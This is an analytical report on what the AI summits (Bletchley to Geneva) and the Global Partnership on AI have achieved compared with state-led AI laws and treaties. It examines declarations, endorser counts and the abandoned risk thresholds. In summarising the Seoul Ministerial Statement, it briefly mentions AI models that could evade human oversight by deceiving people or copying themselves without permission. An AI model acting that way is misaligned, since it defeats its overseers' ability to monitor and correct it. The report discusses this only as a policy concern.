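# What AI summits and the Global Partnership on AI achieve compared with state-led governance

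## How AI governance forums and state-led efforts work

AI governance consists of the laws, treaties, standards, promises and institutions through which governments and other organisations try to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much international AI governance happens in meetings. In 2020 a group of governments launched the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which put officials and outside experts into joint working groups. Since 2023 governments have also held AI summits, where ministers and heads of government meet company executives, academics and campaigners. Over the same period the European Union passed a law on AI, the Council of Europe adopted a treaty, and the United Nations began its own process. People disagree about what the meetings have achieved compared with the laws, partly because they use "achieve" in several senses at once.

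### Who sits in the room, who decides, and what binds

A multistakeholder forum is a standing body or recurring meeting in which governments take part alongside companies, researchers and civil society (organisations outside government and business, such as rights groups, trade unions and charities). A state-led effort is a law, treaty, executive order or intergovernmental process in which only governments decide, even if they consult others. One can classify an effort by asking who takes part, who decides, and what binds the participants afterwards.

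Who takes part is the least informative of these, because governments that write binding rules also invite outsiders to contribute. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, give the example of the EU's AI Act. A large group of stakeholders worked on drafts of the codes for general-purpose AI models, while the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, oversees compliance with the Act. The stakeholders had influence, perhaps a lot, but a public authority kept the final say. ICANN, the nonprofit corporation that manages the internet's system of names and numbers, is at the other extreme. Unlike any AI summit, it has a board that answers to "the stakeholders of the internet", and governments play a limited part.

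A summit produces two kinds of text, declarations and voluntary commitments. Governments endorse a declaration, but it creates no legal duty. A voluntary commitment is a public promise, usually by a company, that no authority can enforce. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) classes both as "voluntary outcomes", which is accurate about their legal force. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in the New Delhi Declaration as published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026). By contrast, a regulator or a court can act against a company that breaks a law.

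Agreements that governments reach without involving anyone else are not always enforceable. For example, the G7 group of rich democracies alone decided on its 2023 code of conduct for AI developers, but the code cannot be enforced.

### The summits as hybrids

The AI summits fit neither definition cleanly. Attendance at the first, held at Bletchley Park in England, was multistakeholder. The guest list in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) included the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. But only governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, so it was a decision of states. Six months later, in Seoul, companies made their own promises in a separate document, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments ("frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time).

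Summit hosts have also reserved some meetings for a smaller group of the invited governments. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo from Oxford, describes how Britain invited 28 governments (counting the EU as one) to a ministerial first day at Bletchley. A smaller group of leaders met on the second day and agreed an extra statement on safety testing. The hosts in Seoul kept the guest list and the split, and invited China only to the ministers' meeting, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, an account by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute.

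Later hosts added more functions. Anne Bouverot, the French president's special envoy for the Paris summit, told the start-up news site Maddyness that France was organising "a mix of VivaTech, Choose France, and a diplomatic event", the first two being a technology trade fair and an investment drive. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* puts the resulting investment pledges to France at more than €109 billion. These pledges were a success for the host, but they have no bearing on whether AI governance improves.

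Summit attendance has grown sharply. Britain capped Bletchley at 100 people from 30 countries, CSIS reports, and Paris had more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. NeGD's *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, a post on an Indian government site, puts in-person attendance at New Delhi at about 600,000. That figure counts everyone who came over six days, so it can't be compared with Bletchley's to show how many people took part in negotiations. The next summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, a Swiss minister announced in July 2026 (La Télé, *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève*, 2026).

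| Summit | Date | Host | Official theme | Scale | Main output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Park, "AI Safety Summit" | 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | Risks of frontier AI | 100 people, 30 countries | Bletchley Declaration |
| Seoul, "AI Seoul Summit" | 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea and United Kingdom | Safety, innovation, inclusivity | Bletchley's guest list, with leaders online | Frontier AI Safety Commitments |
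| Paris, "AI Action Summit" | 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | Public interest AI, work, culture, trust, global governance | Over 1,000 people, over 100 countries | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI |
| New Delhi, "AI Impact Summit" | 16–21 February 2026 | India | Seven "chakras" (pillars), from skills to energy use | About 600,000 attendees, delegations from over 100 countries | New Delhi Declaration |
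| Geneva | 21–22 June 2027 | Switzerland | "Bridging Innovation and Trust" | Still to come | Still to come |

### How a host prepares a summit

The AI summit series has no founding charter, no permanent secretariat and no formal membership that could vote on hosts. Velasco and colleagues call the choice of host "ad hoc", and governments volunteer. The Swiss government, which had worked with India on the preparations, confirmed in January 2026 that it intended to host the 2027 summit. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026), the final decision was left to the Delhi summit in February. There the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, announced that Geneva was ready and, as Swissinfo reported, named the United Arab Emirates as host for 2028.

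The host then appoints a small team close to the head of government. Britain gave two representatives of the prime minister, the investor Matt Clifford and the former diplomat Jonathan Black, about three months to bring countries and experts together, according to Computer Weekly's *Bletchley Park to host UK government AI safety summit*. France's team was much larger. Bouverot had five thematic envoys, each working with international contact groups of governments and outsiders, and she reported to a similarly mixed steering committee, according to a paper in the files of the Council of the European Union. The working groups included more than 700 stakeholders, according to the AI Action Summit's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*. For Geneva, the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) names Fabiola Gianotti,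 the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, as delegate and estimates that the main event will cost around 6 million Swiss francs. That is very little by the standards of international institutions, so a summit can be worth holding even if it achieves little.

The host also picks the theme and the guests, and its officials negotiate the declaration with other governments' "sherpas", the personal representatives who prepare a summit for their leaders. They finish most of the drafting before the leaders arrive. EU governments received the Paris text on 7 February 2025, three days before the summit opened, in the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), with a note that the only change was a minor one to the title.

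The New Delhi declaration is a clearer example of a text settled before the summit. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), the revised draft sent to EU delegations and dated 10 February 2026, has a blank for the number of countries and the letters A, B and C in place of the endorsers' names. The rest matches the text India published after the summit, apart from corrections to spelling, punctuation and grammar. Only collecting signatures was left for the summit. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that the declaration came out late on a Saturday, a day after most people expected it, with 88 endorsers. The Indian foreign ministry's list has 92.

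Nobody is responsible for checking what happens after an AI summit ends. During preparations for the Paris summit, for example, a governance working group of 29 states, 6 international organisations, 7 technology companies and 10 civil society organisations met for seven months. It compiled a review of existing AI governance initiatives from what the organisations running them reported, but its rapporteurs chose not to publish it. Although civil society took part, the public account of the work came from the group's co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, one an Indian official and the other French. Their *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* explains that the rapporteurs had "neither the capacity nor the legitimacy" to verify the entries. It also includes a conclusion about the need for a governance system, which the co-chairs say the group had not properly debated.

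### GPAI and the state-led routes

GPAI grew out of the Canadian and French presidencies of the G7. Its founders first imagined a body like the UN's climate science panel. It began in June 2020 with 15 members and several expert working groups. In July 2024 it partnered with the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies that had adopted the first intergovernmental principles on AI in 2019. The partnership has had 46 member countries since February 2026, by the OECD's count.

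Domestic law is the most direct state-led route. The EU's AI Act regulates "high-risk" uses of AI as well as general-purpose models, and China has rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and public chatbots. Such laws bind anyone who does business in the territory, so those of a large market can cover most of the world's big developers.

A treaty binds the states that ratify it, and they must then implement it domestically. The main example for AI is the 2024 framework convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU.

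The UN process started in 2024, when the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, which set up a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The first Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026, drew several thousand people from more than 170 countries, La Télé reported. The United Nations presents itself as an "inclusive, transparent and effective platform", and its member states make the decisions.

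A bloc of allied states can move faster because fewer governments have to agree. In 2023 the White House obtained voluntary commitments from leading developers, and the G7 based its code of conduct on them under the Hiroshima AI Process. By early 2025, 49 governments outside the G7 had joined a group of friends of that process, and the OECD had worked out how companies should report on their use of the code. Kerry and colleagues use this example to argue that many overlapping bodies suit AI better than one central body would. Because several bodies contributed, it is hard to credit any single forum with the result.

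### Four tests of achievement

"Achievement" can mean four things here. Output means that a text or body exists. Compliance means that those who made a promise keep it. Behaviour change means that they do something they would not otherwise have done. Coordination means that several of them adopt compatible rules or act together.

In the Seoul company commitments, for example, developers including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI promised to write and apply safety frameworks, which are published policies on how a company will test for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. This output existed on the day of the summit, and no earlier agreement had covered advanced AI companies from so many regions.

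On compliance, CSIS reported after the Paris summit that many signatories had kept their word, though none presented its framework at the event.

A company can meet the commitments without changing its behaviour. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) points out that the commitments drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had. Those three could therefore comply fully without doing anything new. The commitments are much more likely to have influenced a company that had no framework in May 2024 and published one by February 2025. Even then, companies would be coordinating only if their frameworks were similar in important respects, for instance by treating the same test result as a reason to stop. Governments agreed in Seoul to work towards common risk thresholds, which suggests that the commitments had not set them.

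The same tests apply to laws. A statute that nobody enforces has passed the output test and may have passed no other.

### The counterfactual

Behaviour change is the most important test of a forum and the hardest to apply, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the forum, and timing is a poor substitute. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists giving states a "hook" for announcements among the purposes of the summits, and its example is the US executive order on AI, which came out just before Bletchley. The timing doesn't show whether the order would have appeared that month anyway, whether the summit moved the date by a few weeks, or whether the wish to arrive with something to show changed the order's content.

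By the time companies signed commitments at the Seoul summit, the White House commitments and the G7 code already existed. Without the summit, companies would probably have made some of the same promises through those channels, possibly later or in weaker form. The summit deserves credit only for the difference between what they promised in Seoul and what they would have promised anyway. Self-selection makes that difference harder to identify, since a company can decline to sign anything it would find burdensome.

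Velasco and colleagues write that the summits acted as a "forcing function" and "empowered internal safety teams" at AI companies. If they are right, the summits changed companies' behaviour in a way that outsiders would rarely see. But the passage names no company, and the writers are not impartial. Henry de Zoete led the British government's work on Bletchley and helped to negotiate Seoul, and Don Wallace works on policy at Google DeepMind. Their testimony is useful, but it needs support from other evidence, such as a dated internal decision or a comparison with similar companies that did not sign.

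The counterfactual problem also applies to laws, though less severely. A company may do what a law requires because its customers want the same thing. But enforcement produces orders, fines and product withdrawals that can be traced to the legal duty.

The AI summits have never had the power to bind governments. Velasco and colleagues stress that the series is "not a formal governance institution with decision-making authority" and describe it as a place for dialogue and consensus-building. Compliance is close to meaningless for much of what the summits produce. The New Delhi Declaration, for example, mostly "takes note of" or "recognizes" voluntary initiatives, which doesn't commit governments to any action. It seems fair, then, to also ask whether a summit changed what governments pay attention to and whether it gave them information they lacked.

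In 2024, CSIS judged that after the Bletchley summit AI safety was "firmly entrenched as a top AI policy concern". After the Paris summit, less than a year later, another CSIS analyst found that the concept seemed to have disappeared from the official summit documents. Bletchley therefore influenced the summits' own agenda, but the effect did not last, at least on paper. Its effect on the information available to policymakers seems more lasting. Bletchley led to an international scientific report on advanced AI, with an interim version at the Seoul summit and a full one a week before Paris. Kerry and colleagues quote the report on how little developers understand about their own models. This shows that policy analysts use the report, but it doesn't show that ministers use it to make decisions.

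Companies at the Seoul summit promised to present their frameworks by the Paris summit, and Velasco and colleagues count those promises among the summit series' successes. Although the summits are non-binding, anyone who credits them with promises that have a deadline should also judge them by whether those promises are kept.

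## What the summit declarations say and who endorsed them

Governments endorsed five main texts at the first four AI summits: the Bletchley Declaration, two documents in Seoul, and one each in Paris and New Delhi. In Seoul, leaders agreed a short declaration on 21 May 2024, and ministers agreed a longer statement the next day. These texts are the easiest evidence about the summits to check, because their wording and lists of endorsers are public. They are mostly evidence of output, the least demanding of the four tests.

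### What governments wrote

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models and singles out risks in cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. It covers both deliberate misuse and loss of control, where a model does something its makers did not intend. Its commitments are much weaker than its warnings. The participating governments set an agenda of building a shared scientific understanding of the risks and developing safety policies in each country, while accepting that national approaches might differ. They also resolved to support an international research network on frontier AI safety. The only future date in the text is for "meeting again in 2024".

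In the declaration, governments affirmed that developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, and encouraged them to be open about their plans. Some accounts overstate this, such as CSIS's, which says the declaration called on developers to submit frontier models for safety testing. Ten countries, the EU and a group of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google backed a separate document on testing, *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023), on 2 November.

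The *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024), the leaders' text from the next summit, names no specific risk. The leaders supported creating AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, and wanted these institutes to cooperate.

The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (AI Seoul Summit, 2024) is far more specific. It describes models that could help non-state actors develop or use chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. The ministers planned to share test data, work on common testing guidelines, and identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. They aimed to have proposals for these thresholds ready before the Paris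 summit, which is the only deadline in the five texts that governments set for their own work.

The Paris statement is mostly about topics other than safety. In the version published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), signatories wanted to narrow digital divides, avoid market concentration, and study how AI affects jobs and energy use. The only risks they promised to keep addressing were those to "information integrity". They commended the earlier summits for their work on safety but added nothing to it. Several of the "concrete actions" had already been taken, since the founding members "have launched" a platform for public interest AI and participants "have discussed" energy. The platform had nine founding countries, among them France, India, Kenya and Germany, according to a footnote in the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025). Signatories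 also reaffirmed their commitment to start the UN's Global Dialogue and scientific panel. They listed several forthcoming AI events but not the next summit in the series.

The words "risk", "safety" and "governance" no longer appear in the New Delhi declaration. The nearest thing to a warning in the text from India's Ministry of External Affairs is a remark that it "remains important" to understand "potential security aspects". Endorsers took note of a charter on access to AI resources, a shared collection of successful AI applications, a network of scientific institutions and a playbook on workforce training, among other things. They also recognised a shared collection of security tools and benchmarks.

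| Text | Endorsers | Specific risks named | Deadline for governments | Next summit mentioned | Uses of "voluntary" / "non-binding" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Cybersecurity, biotechnology, disinformation, loss of control and others | None | Yes | 0 / 0 |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders), May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | None | None | Yes | 0 / 0 |
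| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Chemical and biological weapons, evasion of human oversight | Threshold proposals before Paris | Yes | 0 / 0 |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Information integrity, market concentration | None | No | 1 / 0 |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | None | None | No | 10 / 3 |

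Governments in New Delhi spelled out their text's lack of legal force much more often than governments at earlier summits did, but the last column does not show that the earlier texts were more binding. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) records that the European Commission told EU governments the Paris statement would be a "non-binding instrument", a phrase that does not appear in the statement itself. The Council's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026) records that the EU used its procedure for non-binding instruments again for New Delhi.

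### Who endorsed what

The Bletchley list has 28 countries, including the US and China, plus the EU. New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024, almost a year after the summit.

The Seoul summit produced two statements. Ten countries and the EU endorsed the leaders' statement, the same governments that backed the testing statement at Bletchley. The ministers' statement had 27 countries and the EU, almost as many as the 29 signatories at Bletchley. Mexico and New Zealand had joined since Bletchley, while Brazil, Ireland and China did not sign again. CSIS compares 29 signatories at Bletchley with 11 in Seoul and 61 in Paris, which makes support appear to have collapsed in Seoul because the 11 are only those who endorsed the leaders' statement.

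Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, in *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), lists China among the governments at the ministers' sessions. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) also reports that China was present that day but was not part of the agreement. Neither account explains why China did not join.

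Published totals for Paris vary, but the best figure is 58 countries. The Canadian list and the Élysée's French text, dated 11 February, both show 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, or 60 names in all. CGTN's *Why won't U.S., UK sign AI pact despite criticism* (2025) gave 61 countries on 13 February 2025, and the Law Gazette counted 60 national governments plus the EU and the African Union. Part of the confusion probably came from the French presidency, because an English version of the Élysée's release with the same date has 73 entries. It lists Estonia twice, omits Cambodia, and includes the AI company Hugging Face and the university Sciences Po.

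The US and Britain refused to sign in Paris, apparently for opposite reasons. Britain found the statement too thin. Twycross (2025), a British minister, wrote to a member of the House of Lords that the government agreed with much of the statement but felt it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*).

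The Law Gazette reported that the US government declined to explain its reasons. CSIS writes that the Americans "reportedly chafed" at the emphasis on multilateralism and at references to inclusivity, diversity and environmental challenges. This account is second-hand, but it fits the vice president's speech at the summit. News coverage focused on these two refusals, but Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye are also on the Bletchley list and missing from the Paris one. It is unclear from the lists whether those four objected or just didn't get round to signing.

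The New Delhi counts differ because countries kept joining. The National's *New global AI declaration* (2026) reported 86 countries and two international organisations on 22 February 2026, matching the 88 endorsers from the day before. The Indian Embassy in Belgrade's copy of the declaration, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), lists 89 endorsers, including Bangladesh. By 24 February, Costa Rica and Guatemala had brought the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The Indian foreign ministry's undated list adds Colombia, for 92. The total had probably reached 92 by 12 March, when Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) described the US as having joined 91 other endorsers.

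This final list includes the US and the other G7 countries, as well as China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel. Of the original 28 Bletchley countries, only Nigeria and Türkiye are missing. Seven countries that signed in Paris, including South Africa and Thailand, did not endorse the New Delhi text. Of the five texts, only the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations were endorsed by both the US and China.

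### Did wider endorsement cost content?

Critics of the later summits often say that hosts got more signatures by asking for less. Dawn reported that experts criticised the New Delhi text for offering voluntary initiatives instead of concrete pledges. The table is consistent with this view, since the number of countries rose from 28 to 58 to 90 while the severe risks and the deadline disappeared from the declarations.

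But the pattern across summits is weak evidence of a trade-off. There are only five texts, and several other things changed along with the number of endorsers. Each host chose a different theme, and a new US administration took office three weeks before the Paris summit. The pattern also has exceptions. The Seoul leaders' declaration had the fewest endorsers and named no specific risk, while the Bletchley declaration warned of catastrophe and still had American and Chinese support.

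The language on severe risks disappeared between Seoul and Paris, more likely because France, the host, chose to move away from safety than because it was bargaining for signatures. Norway and Uruguay, both new to the list in Paris, seem unlikely to have refused to sign a sentence about biological weapons. If France was bargaining for the broadest support, it did so badly, because it lost the US and Britain.

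Unlike the Paris statement, the New Delhi text contains no reference to the UN, inclusivity or diversity, and it treats energy use as a matter of efficiency. Similar subjects reportedly bothered the Americans in Paris, where the US did not sign, but it signed in New Delhi. The references to inclusivity and multilateral bodies were already in a draft of the Paris statement that the Council of the European Union circulated on 7 February 2025, and France kept them in the final version. The main change after that date was to replace a sentence about having "worked towards a mapping" of AI governance with one taking note of discussions elsewhere.

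This suggests, but doesn't prove, that India cut language to win American support. Proof would require an early Indian draft with stronger language that negotiators later removed. The near-final draft that the Council of the European Union circulated on 10 February 2026 came too late to show any bargaining. India may simply have wanted a declaration about access and development from the start.

Comparing groups within a single summit gives better evidence, because the host, date and theme stay the same. At Bletchley, the full group including China agreed on general principles, and a smaller group without China went further on testing. The pattern was similar at Seoul, where again only ten countries and the EU endorsed a further document on cooperation between safety institutes, *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024). China attended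 the ministers' meeting that produced the most specific risk language in the series, but did not endorse the result. There is probably some trade-off between breadth and content, at least when the content is safety testing and the extra country is China. However, the hosts caused some of this pattern by deciding in advance to keep China out of the leaders' sessions.

Britain's conduct doesn't fit the trade-off neatly. It refused to endorse the Paris statement on the grounds that it was unclear about global governance and had too little on national security. A year later it endorsed a text that mentions neither. Either its priorities had changed or it had other reasons for refusing in Paris that it didn't state.

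### The missing risk thresholds

The ministers' promise in Seoul to work on risk thresholds is the best test of whether one summit's work carried over to the next, because it named a topic and a date. A threshold would be an agreed level of ability, such as how much a model helps someone build a biological weapon, at which the model would be too dangerous to release without safeguards. If governments shared such thresholds, a developer would face the same limits in each country.

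The British government's press release on this promise, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (UK government), announced that "27 nations commit to work together on severe AI risks". The ministers used weaker wording. They "plan to collaborate" on thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before Paris. Under that wording, a government could claim to have kept its promise after a single inconclusive meeting.

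Neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi Declaration mentions thresholds. They were already absent from the 7 February 2025 draft of the Paris statement, so they were not cut because of last-minute arguments at the summit. The Paris signatories did not announce the promised proposals, extend the deadline or explain why there was nothing to consider.

Officials may have continued the work less visibly, and researchers certainly kept discussing the subject. Brookings notes that the International AI Safety Report published before the New Delhi summit discusses thresholds for dangerous capabilities. But independent experts wrote that report, whereas the ministers had planned proposals for governments to consider. The report's discussion of thresholds does not show that any government has accepted one.

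### The case for one text with the US and China on it

Defenders of the New Delhi Declaration can reply that its signatories matter more than its content, since the US and China are the two leading AI powers and agree on little. MLex's *New Delhi Declaration unites US, EU, China behind India-led AI framework* (2026) called the result a "diplomatic victory" for India. Brookings says the American endorsement may signal openness to voluntary cooperation, even though the US still rejects binding rules and new international bodies. American support may also help the summits survive. After Paris, some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for an end to the series. If the US had refused to sign again, those officials would have had a stronger case, and governments might have lost a regular occasion for American and Chinese ministers to discuss AI in the same room.

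This argument is reasonable, and it applies best to Bletchley, where both governments accepted in writing that AI could cause catastrophic harm, a position others can hold them to. It is much weaker for New Delhi, because both governments already wanted wide adoption of AI, and endorsing it didn't require either to change its position. The New Delhi declaration's value depends on whether the two go on to do something harder together, and it contains no plan for that.

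### What signatures cannot show

The EU and the US both endorsed the Leaders' Declaration at the AI summit in India, despite holding opposite views on global AI governance. The European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) presents the EU's endorsement as part of "strengthening global AI governance". At the same summit, the White House's science adviser said that the US totally rejected such governance. Both could sign comfortably because the declaration doesn't contain the word "governance".

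The number of signatures is also a poor measure of effort. Colombia, Costa Rica and Guatemala could add their names after the New Delhi summit ended because endorsing the text required no law, budget or report.

Missing signatures are just as hard to interpret. Britain did not sign the Paris statement but signed agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit. China did not endorse the ministers' statement in Seoul, which praised AI safety institutes, but CSIS reported that China had set up its own counterpart to such an institute less than a year later.

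## Whose priorities shape the summits

Speeches, consultations and records of who was admitted to which meetings give better evidence of who set a summit's agenda and who gained from it than a list of endorsers, which reveals neither. These sources show that American and Indian leaders treated the later summits largely as a way to spread AI, while rights groups and safety researchers wanted limits on its use.

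### The American case for innovation first

The US vice president, JD Vance, told the Paris summit in February 2025 that he was there to discuss "AI opportunity" before AI safety. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said, according to The Washington Times (2025). He thought the winners would be those who built power plants and chip factories, and he invited other countries to work with American firms. He also argued that restricting AI now would "unfairly benefit incumbents" and paralyse a very promising technology. Nextgov's *Vance calls for more open AI policy at Paris summit* (2025) lists four priorities from the speech, including limiting the displacement of workers. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomed the speech as a rejection of European-style precaution.

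Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, took the argument further in New Delhi a year later. A focus on "safety and speculative risks", he said, "entrenches incumbents, and isolates developing countries" from the AI economy (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He didn't explain how, but the usual reasoning is that complying with a rule costs a small firm nearly as much as a large one, so rules protect large companies. Countries that wait for international rules before adopting AI would also fall further behind. Kratsios compared AI to nuclear power, which he thought fear had held back for decades.

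He objected to international rules, but not to all regulation. He said AI governance "must be local" and complained of "a general atmosphere of fear" in forums such as the UN's Global Dialogue. He also called policy frameworks that protect the public "necessary" for trust in AI, and said the administration wanted a national law that would protect children and workers.

Kratsios instead offered the American AI Exports Program, which helps other countries buy American chips, cloud services and models and run them on their own territory. He said that developing countries in particular were held back by a lack of money and technical skill. Several US agencies, including the Export-Import Bank, had started AI programmes to help with financing, as had a new World Bank fund. The Peace Corps would send volunteers to provide technical help. A "National Champions Initiative" would include partner countries'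 own AI companies in the American packages.

This offer is more concrete than anything in the New Delhi Declaration, and a country without data centres may well prefer it to another statement of principles. But it is hard to reconcile with the complaint about incumbents. In the same speech, Kratsios boasted that the four largest American AI companies, which are the incumbents, would spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure that year. He gave no evidence that safety rules had helped these companies or kept any developing country out.

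On the summit's opening day, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) predicted this sales pitch in *US Delegation Heads to India AI Summit Intent on 'Domination'* and objected that the US now treated allies "as customers rather than partners". They also point out that the first Trump administration worked with allies to establish the OECD's AI principles. Hickok and Rotenberg run the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a network of AI policy and human rights experts. Rotenberg helped draft the OECD principles, so he has a stake in the multilateral approach.

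Some supporters of regulation also worry about incumbents. Amba Kak, who directs the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, attended the Bletchley summit and praised its commitments on testing models before release. But she also warned of "further entrenching the dominance of a handful of private actors", according to the institute. Kratsios sees the same danger but thinks public oversight causes it, while Kak thinks oversight is the remedy.

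### India's case for adoption and access

India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, argued for AI adoption as a matter of fairness. "AI must be democratized," he said, and it should include and empower people "especially across the Global South", according to the Prime Minister's Office's *PM's address at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). His argument reflects a widespread fear, described by Brookings, that costs, regulation or systems designed for other people's needs will exclude much of the world. Brookings cites India's plan to use AI in public services across 22 languages as an example of a practical response.

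According to the UN's scientific panel on AI, the US has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, leaving roughly 10% for all other countries. The panel also concluded that the gap between countries comes from unequal capacity to influence how AI develops as well as unequal access to it. If so, importing a foreign system closes only part of the gap.

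India and the US both wanted faster AI adoption, but Modi also supported safety and global governance. He told the other leaders that the Global South's priorities belonged "at the center of governance" and proposed transparent "glass box" safety rules and a trusted global framework for data, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *PM's remarks in Leaders' Plenary Session during the India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

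India had commercial reasons too. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) describes the event as a way to win business for a technology sector whose outsourcing firms could lose work to automation. India could still be right that poorer countries need access.

### Did trade promotion displace scrutiny?

Critics of the Paris and New Delhi summits agree that the hosts focused too much on promotion, but they differ on what was neglected. Safety researchers wanted governments to deal with severe risks from advanced models. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* complained that President Macron had turned "a pivotal safety summit" into a showcase for French start-ups such as Mistral. Some participants in Paris seemed to have little patience for safety, judging by their response to the international scientific report on the subject. The *AI Action Summit Report* from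 ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, calls the scientific report "somewhat out of kilter" with a summit that looked to "tools not rules", and records that a former Chinese ambassador to Britain suggested "TL:DR" (too long, didn't read).

Rights groups were more concerned with what governments already do with AI. Amnesty International's *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices of governments* (2026) cites facial recognition in India and an automated system in Telangana state that, according to Amnesty's research, shut thousands of people out of welfare. Amnesty called engagement with civil society on rights "woefully absent" from the New Delhi summit, and judged the summit series "largely irrelevant and ineffective" at producing binding protections. The second criticism is a little unfair, since no AI summit has had the power to bind anyone.

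To prove displacement, critics would need to show that the hosts would otherwise have done more to scrutinise AI. Bletchley is the obvious comparison because its host concentrated on safety, but it was small and closed, and few civil society groups got in. The later summits were much more open and included other concerns. Müller and Spielkamp, in *AI Action Summit in Paris*, thought the debate about AI's environmental cost had permanently entered international politics there, though their organisation, AlgorithmWatch, campaigns on such issues. People who spoke to Computer Weekly for its *AI Action Summit review* agreed that Paris had made more room for competing visions of AI, but worried about the push for deregulation.

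The loss is clearest for severe risks, which the declarations stopped mentioning, and for regulation, which became less acceptable to discuss. After New Delhi, Mozilla's *Behind the Velvet Rope* (2026) reported that regulation had become "a faux pas" and the EU "a magnet for criticism". Mozilla was pleased, however, that open source and access to resources were so prominent in the sessions and voluntary agreements, and it saw nothing unusual in a host using a summit to seek investment.

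### What people asked for when consulted

Two large consultations give some idea of what people outside government wanted. One, held before the UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026, drew over 1,500 written submissions in six months. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Capacity-building means helping countries acquire the skills, infrastructure and institutions to use AI. Most other groups ranked safety first, and transparency, accountability and human oversight also scored highly.

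This is probably the most direct evidence that governments' priorities differ from those of other participants, because all of them answered the same consultation. It also weakens the idea that safety is mainly a concern of rich countries. The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group. Confirming this would require rankings broken down by region and type of organisation together, since African charities and African governments might disagree, or the safety-first answers might come mostly from other regions.

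The ranking has other limits. Organisations that choose to write to the UN about AI governance are likely to be worried about AI. First choices also don't show how strong a preference is, and a government that put capacity-building first may have considered safety almost as important.

Companies used the consultation to ask for influence as well as policies. CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology firms, wrote that the dialogue would succeed if industry and other stakeholders took part "on equal footing with governments".

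The other consultation took place in late 2024, before the Paris summit. A coalition including the civic platform Make.org, the nonprofit The Future Society and the university Sciences Po gathered views from more than 10,000 citizens and 200 experts, according to The Future Society's *Citizens and Experts Unite*. Citizens could propose ideas online and vote on other people's. The organisers' main finding, in *Consultations ahead of the AI Summit*, was that citizens, academics and civil society agreed on stronger regulation. Supporters of the online part included the insurer AXA and the consultancy Capgemini Invent, which suggests that the exercise was not anti-business.

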